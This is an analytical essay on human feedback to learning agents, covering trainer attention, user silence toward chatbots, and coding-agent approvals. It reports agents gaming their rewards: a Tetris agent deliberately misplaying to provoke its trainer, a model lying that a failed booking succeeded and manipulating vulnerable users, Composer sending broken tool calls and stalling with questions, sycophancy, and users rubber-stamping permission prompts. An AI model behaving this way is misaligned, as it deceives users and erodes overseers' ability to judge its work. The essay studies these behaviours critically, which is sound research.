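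Knox and colleagues also claim to have established the first causal connection between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention. Earlier research had found that preschool children who misbehave often get more attention from their teachers, but that was only a correlation. Researchers can't randomly assign children to misbehave, but they can do this with a computer agent. However, random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if nobody is excluded, and when everyone was included, misbehaviour had no significant effect on feedback. The causal claim depends on the subset, which the researchers chose by looking at how the training had turned out.

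### Why extra feedback might not have helped

The authors offer two explanations for why more feedback did not produce better agents. One is that people gave it on the wrong moves. An agent that always takes the move it rates highest gets feedback that helps it distinguish between the best few options, whereas one that often plays badly learns to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which is little use for choosing the best.

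Feedback on bad moves may even do harm, because the agent used a simple model that predicted feedback as a weighted sum of 46 features of the board. Suppose there is only one feature, the depth of an empty column at the side. A trainer gives 3 to a move that leaves the column one square deep, 4 if it is two squares deep and −4 if it is six. A straight line through the first two scores slopes upwards, so the agent correctly prefers two squares to one. The third score is also accurate, but the best-fitting line through all three slopes downwards, so the agent now wrongly prefers one square.

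The other explanation is that the feedback got worse, perhaps because the agent's behaviour frustrated people. The paper suggests separating the two explanations by keeping the moves each agent experienced but replacing the trainers' scores with scores from a single fixed rule. If agents that had misbehaved still learned less, the choice of moves would explain the difference. The paper does not report running this test.

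Across the full set of trainers, the agents did not receive significantly more feedback, so one would not expect them to learn more. There may therefore be less to explain than the authors suggest.

### Neither exploration nor exploitation

Reinforcement learning researchers usually divide actions into exploitation (taking the action that currently looks best) and exploration (trying another to find out whether it is better). Knox and colleagues argue that the reactive agent's bad moves are neither. The agent predicts a higher score for some other move, so they are not exploitation. They do provide information about unfamiliar moves, but that may be only a side effect when their purpose is to make the trainer respond.

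The argument works only if the agent's estimates leave out its effect on the trainer, as the authors partly acknowledge. If an agent could predict that one bad move would bring ten more responses, and valued those responses enough, it would rate the bad move highest, and making that move would be ordinary exploitation.

The paper identifies a purpose that designers can easily overlook, which is that the Tetris agent was supposed to use the extra feedback to play better by itself later. In earlier work that the paper cites, Nicolescu and Mataric's robot repeated a failed action to signal that it needed help, and the person's help got it past the immediate problem.

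### The objection that the agent manipulates its trainer

Knox and colleagues call the tactic a manipulation, but they also consider whether it is a form of communication, or a punishment for inattention, since some trainers seemed to care how well their agent did. They warn that an agent able to manipulate its trainer should not necessarily do so, because feedback takes human effort. They suggest that a more sophisticated agent might call on the trainer only when it lacks confidence in its decisions.

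The reactive rule applies whether or not the agent needs help. If the kitchen robot followed this rule, it would start putting cups in the drawer once its owner stopped saying "good", even if it had already learned that they go on the shelf. The owner would have to keep praising the robot to keep the cups on the shelf.

The tactic also misleads trainers who do not know the rule, because they will reasonably assume that a bad move shows what the agent has failed to learn. This may waste their time and distort their feedback. In the dog-training study by MacGlashan and colleagues, people judged the same step more kindly if the dog had behaved badly before. An agent that plays badly and then returns to normal might therefore earn praise for moves that have not improved.

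This is hard to reconcile with the lesson about honesty that the authors drew from their first experiment. They called it ethically questionable to deceive trainers in order to improve an agent's performance, and the misbehaving agents did not perform better.

An agent can seek feedback more openly. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent by Thomaz and Breazeal that tries to undo its last action when somebody punishes it. This shows the person that the agent is learning, which encourages them to use punishment more, and the agent does well with less feedback. Li and colleagues displayed the agent's score or its uncertainty. An agent can also ask for feedback directly, but this can backfire. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which a robot's constant questions annoyed the people teaching it, and some reported losing track of what they were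 teaching.

### If an agent learned the tactic by itself

The agent's designers intended the misbehavior that Knox's doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), describes as intentional on the agent's part. They wrote the rule that caused it, could see when the rule applied, and could remove it. A TAMER agent could not have arrived at this strategy itself, because it chooses each move based only on immediate feedback and would never accept a lower score now for more attention later.

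An agent that looks further ahead might gain by influencing its trainer. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) analyses a system that selects content for users. The system may have an incentive to control a user's opinions if the content changes those opinions and the changes affect the system's objective. A trainer's attention could play the same part as the user's opinions if the agent tries to maximise the total feedback it receives and its moves affect how often the trainer responds.

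The paper's remedy breaks the second link by training the content system on clicks predicted as if it had not changed the user's opinions, so it gains nothing by changing them. The equivalent for a Tetris agent would be to score each move by the feedback a fully attentive trainer would have given, so that the agent gains nothing by provoking a response.

An agent that could learn such a tactic will not necessarily do so. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) proposes testing for this by comparing the agent's policy with the one the same training would have produced if the agent's actions could not affect the user's later preferences. If the two policies ever differ, the agent is exploiting its influence. The 2012 agent would pass a version of this test for trainers' attention, because its rule would have been the same even if bad play had no effect on trainers.

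Agents can also learn to prolong their training without any such rule, as the Q-learning agent did when it stepped back and forth to collect praise. Amershi and colleagues report that people give more reward than punishment, and that many agents that value long-term reward therefore avoid the goal they are being taught. In their example, people guide a simulated robot frog to water. Suppose the trainer's feedback averages 0.2 per step, and reaching the water brings 1 but ends the session. With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever is worth 20, so the frog would stay away from the water and seem to its trainer to need more teaching.

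The Tetris rule counted any response, including "bad", so it gave the agent a reason to make its faults visible, whereas an agent trained to win approval has a reason to hide them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

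Nobody had programmed these tactics, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model had already had safety training. In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who would reward it for doing so, even when they were only 2% of the total, and behaved appropriately with most of the others. It identified these users from background details suggesting, for example, that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Adding more safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. A test on ordinary users could easily miss such targeted manipulation, whereas anyone watching the Tetris agent could see its bad moves.

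An agent trained for approval might also benefit from its supervisor's inattention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that training on human feedback can reinforce poor oversight. If a tired supervisor approves everything, the agent has no incentive to get the supervisor's attention. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at chosen points to help supervisors regain awareness of what the agent is doing. This could serve the same purpose as the Tetris agent's bad moves without misleading anyone about what the agent has learned.

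## Agents that show trainers their score or their uncertainty

An agent can also try to hold its trainer's attention by displaying how the training is going. Knox, who had helped build the misbehaving Tetris agent, tested this idea with Li, Hung and Whiteson. They added a bar graph above the Tetris board and left the agent's play unchanged. Their paper, *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, argues that information should flow both ways between an agent and its trainer, as it does between a student and a teacher.

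### Two bar graphs

One version of the graph showed the agent's score. Each bar stood for a game, and its height was the number of lines the agent had cleared, so trainers could see whether the agent was improving.

The other version showed the agent's uncertainty, with one bar for each move. The researchers counted the agent as uncertain about a board if the trainer had given no feedback on similar boards. The agent describes a board with 46 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. The distance between two boards is the square root of the summed squared differences between these numbers. Uncertainty is a weighted average of the distances (*d*) to the three most similar boards that had received feedback:

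uncertainty = 0.55 × *d*₁ + 0.30 × *d*₂ + 0.15 × *d*₃

If those boards are at distances of 10, 12 and 14, the bar is at 11.2. If the trainer then presses a key, the current board joins the boards with feedback. Its distance from itself is zero, so the three distances become 0, 10 and 12, and the bar drops to 4.8.

"Good" and "bad" feedback lower the uncertainty bar equally, so the graph measures how much of the game the trainer's feedback has covered. It would still show low uncertainty for an agent that had received contradictory feedback on the same board. Li and colleagues chose this simple measure because they expected it to bring in as much feedback as possible. The learning algorithm used neither the score nor the uncertainty, so the graphs could affect learning only by changing what trainers did.

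### A week of Tetris

The researchers recruited 70 people to train an agent online, as often as they liked, for seven days. They dropped 19 who never started or who returned under the wrong ID, leaving 51. The table compares the two groups who saw a graph with the group who saw none.

| | No graph | Score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training | – | 220% more | 128% more |
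| Moves during training | – | 565% more | 274% more |
| Key presses | – | 165% more | 390% more |
| Lines the trained agent cleared per game | 927 | 1,242 | 645 |

Graphs of the agent's score and of its uncertainty both kept people training for longer. People who saw the uncertainty graph gave by far the most feedback, but their agents played worst.

The differences in play could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27 for the score graph and 0.24 for the uncertainty graph), but the abstract reports that performance rose with the score graph. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values. The extra time with the score graph and the extra key presses with the uncertainty graph would still be significant at the usual 5% level, but the extra key presses with the score graph would not (p ≈ 0.07).

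Going by the group averages, trainers who saw the score graph pressed a key to respond only about 40% as often per move as those with no graph. Their agents also made about twice as many moves per minute, probably because trainers could speed up the falling pieces. The trainers seem to have spent much of the extra time watching the score.

People who saw the uncertainty graph pressed a key about 30% more often per move than those who saw no graph, and their feedback declined much more slowly. After 6,000 moves, they were the only group still giving feedback.

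### Pressing a key to lower the bar

To find out why the extra feedback did not help, Li and colleagues looked at which boards received it. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that account for most of the variation in a data set. Two combinations accounted for just over half of the variation between boards. The first was roughly the height of the stack, and the second was whether it bulged or sagged in the middle.

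After the first 600 moves, trainers who saw the agent's score mostly gave feedback on boards with a fairly level stack. Those who saw its uncertainty gave feedback on a much wider range of boards, including many with a bulge in the middle, which the researchers thought would teach the agent little. In the uncertainty group, trainers who gave more focused feedback had better agents.

Focused feedback may have produced better agents, but the effect may also run the other way, because an agent that plays well keeps the stack level and its trainer sees fewer odd boards. The uncertainty group also gave far more feedback, which would make its boards look more spread out on a plot.

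Li and colleagues suspected that some trainers pressed a key on moves they had no opinion about, just to lower the uncertainty bar. To test this, they took recordings of trainers who had seen no graph, added a random "good" or "bad" to a fixed share of the moves where the trainer had been silent, and trained new agents on the altered recordings. When they added feedback to 25% of those moves, the new agents came very close to the real uncertainty group in both final performance and average uncertainty. After the first 400 moves, adding it to 50% matched the group's uncertainty better, so trainers may have become more careless once the agent stopped improving.

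If the simulation is right, the uncertainty graph led people to give noisy feedback where they would otherwise have stayed silent, and a TAMER agent ignores silence. The match is at most weak evidence for this, because the researchers picked the share of noise that fitted, and other kinds of poor feedback might fit equally well.

The researchers explain the results with the management saying "you get what you measure", meaning that people who see a number try to improve it and neglect everything else. The evidence for this is stronger for uncertainty than for the score, because the improvement in play from showing the score was not significant. The uncertainty graph also rewarded trainers sooner, since one key press lowered its bar at once, whereas raising the score took many well-chosen presses.

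Thirty-eight people also filled in a questionnaire. In the uncertainty group, those who scored higher on empathy tended to train worse agents (a correlation of −0.73), perhaps because they wanted to relieve the agent's apparent confusion. But the researchers tested 24 correlations, with about a dozen people in each group, so this one may be a coincidence.

### Families training Mario

The same researchers took the score graph to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a TAMER agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. Of these visitors, 352 were children (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015, *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*). Groups of up to four relatives or friends sat in the same room, facing away from each other, and each person trained an agent for up to 15 minutes.

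All the trainers saw a graph of their own agent's scores. Some groups also saw a leaderboard with each member's first name, rank and latest score. The researchers told some trainers who saw the leaderboard, and some who didn't, that the agent would also learn from their facial expressions, although it used only their key presses.

Li and colleagues present the study as support for two-way feedback and competition. Every trainer saw a score, so the study cannot show whether displaying one helps. The display was not enough to keep feedback up, since feedback still fell sharply.

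The evidence on competition is mixed. In the first report, the leaderboard slightly increased feedback among trainers using only key presses (p = 0.05), but the agents did not play significantly better. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, which analyses 498 of the visitors, found no significant increase in feedback during the first 1,000 steps, but found that competition significantly improved learning and helped the best trainers most.

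This later analysis divided the agents into three clusters by the game level they usually reached, and compared competitive and non-competitive trainers both overall and within each cluster. The level an agent reaches is a result of its training, so comparing only the agents that reached the top level has the same weakness as comparing only the successful trainers in the study of the misbehaving Tetris agent.

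Contrary to the saying about measurement, the museum visitors also did not always try to raise their agents' scores. Finishing a level earned 100 points, and trainers quickly taught Mario to run to the right. Many then preferred to teach more complicated behaviour that earned nothing, such as picking up mushrooms, even though they could see their agents' scores falling and some could see their relatives overtaking them.

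The researchers hoped that faces might eventually provide feedback when people tired of pressing keys. They trained a neural network to tell from a two-second video clip whether the trainer had pressed "good" or "bad". It was right 66% of the time for trainers with neither the leaderboard nor the instruction about faces, and 78% for those with both. Every clip was centred on a key press, so the result doesn't show what could be learned from a trainer's face when no key is pressed. Kate Candon, who works on robots that learn from people's reactions, says in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025) that such implicit feedback proved very hard to use alone. Candon now combines it with buttons for "good job" and "bad job".

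### Feedback that seems to have no effect

People may also stop giving feedback because they cannot see it making any difference. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal observed this in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, the simulated-kitchen study mentioned earlier. Eighteen people taught a character called Sophie to bake a cake by sending it rewards between −1 and 1. They could attach a reward to a particular object, such as the bowl, but the learning algorithm treated it like any other reward. Many people tried attaching rewards to objects at first and then stopped, and many said in interviews that it did not seem to be working.

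Overall, the number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and for many people it approached or passed one. Because of what had happened with Cobot, the researchers had expected people to habituate to teaching and give fewer rewards over time. Some people said they gave more feedback because they had noticed it was helping, even though Sophie did not respond immediately.

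This is a useful but limited counterexample to the idea that feedback always declines. The researchers paid trainers $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie baked, and trainers stopped when they thought they had done enough. The published trend also leaves out the last quarter of training, when satisfied trainers would be most likely to give less feedback.

Nearly 70% of the rewards were positive, and most people favoured praise even in the first quarter, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. One explanation the researchers offer is that people stopped punishing Sophie because she seemed to ignore it. If so, silence after a mistake would mean that the trainer no longer expected criticism to work, and an agent would be wrong to treat it as approval.

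The other explanation is that people were trying to encourage Sophie. The researchers therefore planned a separate channel for motivation, so that people could distinguish "That was good!" from "Doing good Sophie!". MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article, describes a later experiment in which people could direct a reward at Sophie itself. Positive and negative rewards then became more balanced. This suggests that some of the earlier praise was encouragement, which the agent had wrongly treated as a judgment of its last action.

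A separate channel for encouragement could also make a decline in praise easier to interpret. Suppose the kitchen robot's trainer says "good" after 60 of the first 100 cups, but says it after 20 of them only to encourage the robot. If the trainer later stops encouraging it but still approves of 40 cups in every 100, praise falls by a third even though the trainer's opinion of the work has not changed. With two channels, the robot would see that only the encouragement had stopped.

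Sophie could also show uncertainty, but without a graph. When several actions seemed equally good, Sophie turned to look at each of the objects involved before choosing one. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) compared this version with one that did not look around. In both, people could click on an object to suggest what Sophie should use next. People made fewer suggestions to the version that looked around than to the other when Sophie had few actions to choose from, and more when it had many.

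The Tetris researchers had hoped their uncertainty graph would do this. One difference is that Sophie's glances reflected a choice the agent was about to make, so the trainer could help by settling it, while the Tetris bar reflected a lack of past feedback, which any key press would reduce. According to Li and colleagues, the glances reduced redundant suggestions but did not improve Sophie's learning any further.

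### Using the attention a trainer already gives

A robot can also make better use of the attention its trainer already gives. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' cup-pushing robot saves its experiments for when someone is watching.

Suppose the kitchen robot has 50 cups to put away and its trainer watches 10 of them being put away. If the robot tries a new place for every fifth cup, whether or not the trainer is watching, it makes 10 experiments and the trainer sees about two. If it experiments only with half of the watched cups, it makes five experiments and the trainer sees them all. The second approach gives the robot more than twice as many chances for useful feedback from half as many experiments. It also avoids about eight unwatched experiments, which the robot would count as successes if it took silence for approval.

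The robot has to know when someone is watching or ask for attention. The group's cup-sorting robot asks when it has no approved action to fall back on. Its requests should become rarer as it learns, whereas the Tetris uncertainty graph changed with every piece. People generally habituate more slowly to less frequent events, so occasional requests may stay effective longer than a constantly changing graph.

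The twelve-person trial of the cup-sorting robot does not tell us whether people would still look up at the hundredth request.

### Whether the displays would wear off

Trainers see a graph repeatedly, so they could habituate to it as they do to the agent's behaviour. The museum sessions lasted 15 minutes or less, which is far too short to test this. The Tetris study lasted a week, but Li and colleagues report feedback by number of moves, not by day or session, so their results don't distinguish someone who made 6,000 moves in one evening from someone who came back every day.

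The score graph also adds new bars less often as the agent improves. A Tetris line has ten squares and a piece has four, so clearing 1,000 lines takes about 2,500 pieces. A beginner that clears 10 lines finishes a game in well under a hundred moves, so its trainer soon sees a new bar. An expert's trainer may wait thousands of moves for the next bar while the current one rises slowly. If that trainer stops responding, it may be because the graph has become dull or because the agent doesn't need any more help.

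Cobot's new features kept some of the interest they first aroused, which gives some reason to expect that the novelty would fade but part of the benefit would remain.

A longer study could test for habituation the way experimenters did with the rats and the light. Once feedback had fallen, the researchers could replace the score graph with a different display of the same scores, without changing the agent's policy. If feedback recovered, habituation to the graph would explain the decline better than tiredness or satisfaction with the agent. The researchers would also need to check whether the renewed feedback was useful, since trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave plenty of feedback that apparently taught the agent nothing.

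## Users who say nothing to chatbots and coding agents

Most of the trainers in the earlier cases knew they were training something, but most chatbot users only want an answer, so developers have relied mainly on paid raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that this model scores highly. Raters may get bored or careless, but they can't stay silent, because the developer pays them to choose.

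Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that raters follow the researchers' guidelines, whereas users have their own goals. Users know what they wanted from an answer, but they don't have to tell the developer whether they got it.

### How often users respond

Buttons give the clearest feedback, but few people press them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google programmers who used a chat assistant in the company's internal code editor for nine weeks. The programmers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down after 0.6% of their roughly 36,000 messages. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. By comparison, Cobot's users responded to 5% of its actions.

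People also give feedback in their follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of each follow-up, and it found approval or annoyance in about 8% of all messages, 13 times as many as had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its labels matched human labels three-quarters of the time. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-ups in WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free use of GPT models.

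| Where | Form of feedback | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | a heart | 0.1% of the chatbot's messages |
| Google's coding chat | thumbs up or down | 0.6% of messages |
| Google's coding chat | tone of the user's message | 7% negative, 1% positive |
| WildChat | content of the follow-up | 17% negative, 1% positive |

The rate of feedback depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in about nine out of ten follow-ups. They counted any rephrased request and any request for something missing, such as an axis label on a chart, while *WildReward* looked for explicit feedback. The hand-labelled sample is also small, and almost half its follow-ups came from the fifth message or later, so a few long conversations strongly affect the result.

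All three studies found that complaints outnumber praise. Nam and colleagues suggest this is because a complaint may get the user a better answer, while praise often isn't needed. Chatbot users therefore resemble the punishment-focused trainers who were rare in the rat game. Silence from such trainers is some evidence of approval, but its strength depends on how many dissatisfied users bother to complain.

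*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up. Developers could ask for ratings more often, but the paper also cites earlier work suggesting that frequent requests can make users less satisfied.

### Users who move on and users who leave

When a user immediately asks another question, most of these studies treat the previous answer as having no feedback. Liu and colleagues label it that way, and *WildReward* calls the new message neutral. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on users' own conversations. *Feedback by Design* (2026) says its method separates messages that revise the last answer from those that start a new task.

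Nam and colleagues instead score each message from −1 to 1, with neutral messages at zero, and average the scores over the conversation. One annoyed message scored at −0.5 and nine neutral ones average −0.05. The neutral messages dilute the feedback people did give, as silence did in Cobot's average reward.

Nam and colleagues omit conversations with only one user message, which were a third of the total. They also leave the final answer in every longer conversation unscored, because no user message follows it. With about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 messages, these final answers make up 17% of all answers. They include both answers that solved the problem and answers that made the user give up, the two cases a developer would most want to tell apart.

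Weak evidence suggests that some of these users left because they were dissatisfied. Programmers whose messages had sounded less happy over four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following four. The correlation was only 0.15, and people stop using a tool for many reasons.

Even the feedback that users do express is hard to learn from. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted more than 170,000 examples from conversations and trained models on them with some success. Liu and colleagues found that training a model towards answers users praised and away from those they criticised can make it worse. Some of the praise came from people who had persuaded a chatbot to answer a harmful request. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on answers improved in light of users' complaints, it did better on short questions but not on long,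 complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers evaluate such improvements. They asked two models to revise flawed answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller one 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

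The figures for real conversations are unreliable, because human checks of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with automatic checks. The researchers also discarded all praise, and about half the complaints, because those reflected one person's taste. They did not try to learn from users who said nothing.

### A chatbot trained on hearts

Han and colleagues did use silence when they trained a reward model to predict the chance that a user would send a heart. They labelled each of the chatbot's messages 1 if the user had sent a heart and 0 if not. Only about one message in 1,000 had a heart, so they oversampled those messages to make up a tenth of the million training examples.

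Scoring a response 0 when it gets no heart is close to treating silence as disapproval. Few people send a heart to a tax answer, so a correct one and a wrong one would usually both score 0. People sent hearts mostly for companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often as a friendly way to end the conversation. The resulting reward model predicted well which version of the chatbot would receive more hearts, but seemed poor at telling true answers from false ones.

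The researchers then trained chatbots on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more hearts from real users than a version that gave them no weight, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The chatbot had also learned to say goodbye more often. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and their share rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. That is about 2,100 more "bye" messages per 100,000, and about 28 more hearts. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot replied with one farewell after another. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

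A version that put a third as much weight on hearts gained 9.7% more hearts and did not repeat itself in this way. Han and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights until such behaviour disappears, but consider the underlying problem unsolved.

### Pressing Tab

Programmers who use Cursor, a code editor, give it feedback simply by using it. As they type, a model called Tab suggests what to write next, and they press the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains the model on these choices, using a simplified reward:

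| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts a suggestion | +0.75 |
| The user does not accept it | −0.25 |
| The model suggests nothing | 0 |

If the user accepts with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average. At 10% the average is −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

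In code completion, a user's silence counts against the model, which is reasonable because a user who wants the suggested code has to press Tab to get it. Users do this for their own benefit, not to teach the model, so they have no reason to stop once it works well. Cobot's users, by contrast, could enjoy a roll call without rewarding it, so their silence didn't necessarily mean they disliked it.

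The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, users would therefore have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and seen fewer unwanted ones.

An absent user still causes errors. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system of the same kind, which records a rejection if the user has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. If a phone call distracts the user after one suggestion in ten, the model learns to show only suggestions that an attentive user would have at least a 28% chance of accepting, instead of 25%. It then shows slightly too few suggestions, which is a milder failure than the kitchen robot filling the drawer. Pressing Tab does not show that the code is right, though, and a user who has come to trust the suggestions may accept them with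 little thought.

### A coding agent that avoided judgment

Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how the company collects users' responses, converts them into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. In a trial with users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%.

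The second measure comes close to assuming that no feedback is good feedback. An edit stays in the code if the user is happy with it, but also if nobody has looked at it.

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests it sends to read a file or run a command. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these examples never brought a penalty, and Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

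Ignoring examples with broken calls biases training when the agent can influence which of its actions get a score. Suppose that on a hard task the agent makes a real attempt 95% of the time and sends a broken call 5% of the time. Each failed attempt brings a penalty, which makes further attempts less likely. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so broken calls become more common even though they are never rewarded. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

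Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some of these questions were useful, but nothing in the reward limited how often the agent asked them, and it made far fewer edits until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

The Tab model also gets a reward of zero when it suggests nothing. This works well because the programmer just keeps typing, whereas a Composer user has asked for work and is waiting for it.

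Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone checks on them. Feedback will then be rarer, but they think it will be clearer because users will judge a finished result. This feedback may be harder to trace to a particular mistake, as with the robot whose supervisor waits 40 steps before taking over.

### Approvals and interruptions

Supervising a coding agent is closer to supervising a robot than to rating a chatbot. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user by default to approve each command or change to a file. Users could also interrupt it, or let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer users with experienced ones:

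| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next, and it typically lasts about 45 seconds. The newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and around 10 in the second. The 40% figure is for users with about 750 sessions.

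Anthropic concludes that users move from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Users who had stopped caring would also be expected to interrupt less, but satisfaction seems the more likely explanation given the higher success rate.

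But interruptions would be likely to rise even if experienced users paid less attention. Someone who approves each step can object by refusing, whereas someone who has switched on automatic approval can only interrupt. If a user gets ten approval requests per turn and refuses 3% of them, they object at least once in 26% of turns. If they then switch to automatic approval and interrupt 9% of turns, they interrupt more often but object in almost two-thirds fewer turns. The ten requests are invented, but 3% is the refusal rate Anthropic later reported for all users.

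People also interrupt for reasons that require little vigilance. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. In 32% the user supplied missing technical information or corrections.

Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the start.

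### Do people read the prompts?

A request for permission is a kind of security warning, and most of these warnings are false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Automation complacency is a related problem, in which people who oversee a reliable machine check it less carefully than they should. It would affect users who have switched the requests off.

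Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands are probably safe. To find out whether people notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding job. Partway through, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

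Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The drop fits habituation, but tiredness would also cause it. In the rat experiment, moving the light distinguished between the two. A comparable test would change how the request looks after 50 repetitions and check whether people start reading it again. Unless the experimenters chose the timing at random, the testers who saw the dangerous command late may also have differed from those who saw it early, for example by being fast workers who click through everything.

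Habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because even the early testers missed five in six dangerous commands. They may have grown used to such requests before the study, or failed to recognise the danger. They may also have cared less because a mistake in the test environment could not damage their own code.

At these rates, an agent that learned from approvals would learn almost nothing from each one. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users approve 97% of the safe ones and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. About 0.9 in 1,000 approved commands would still be dangerous, rising to 0.98 in 1,000 after 50 requests. Pressing the approve button would therefore provide about as little information as the silence of a tired, trusting supervisor.

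People do seem to read some requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so at that point, at least, they are present and have the energy to object. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting it is a convenient way to ask for changes, so comparing this figure with the 3% refusal rate doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

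The evidence on permission requests therefore better supports habituation. When actions are approved automatically, users' interruptions show that some people are watching some of the time, but not how many mistakes they miss. An experiment could settle this by planting errors in such sessions and comparing how often new and experienced users step in. Neither the usage figures nor the test with dangerous commands makes this comparison.

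Mitchell and colleagues recommend friction at carefully chosen points, whereas Claude Code had put it at nearly every step. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of the requests with an automatic check by default. In the experiment, this check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its block rate did not decline during the session. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users may pay more attention to rarer requests, but the study did not test this. The study also supported a product change that Anthropic wanted to make. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

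### When approval rewards flattery

A developer who distrusts silence can rely on the users who do respond, but that can make a model sycophantic. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

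OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so how much they contributed remains uncertain.

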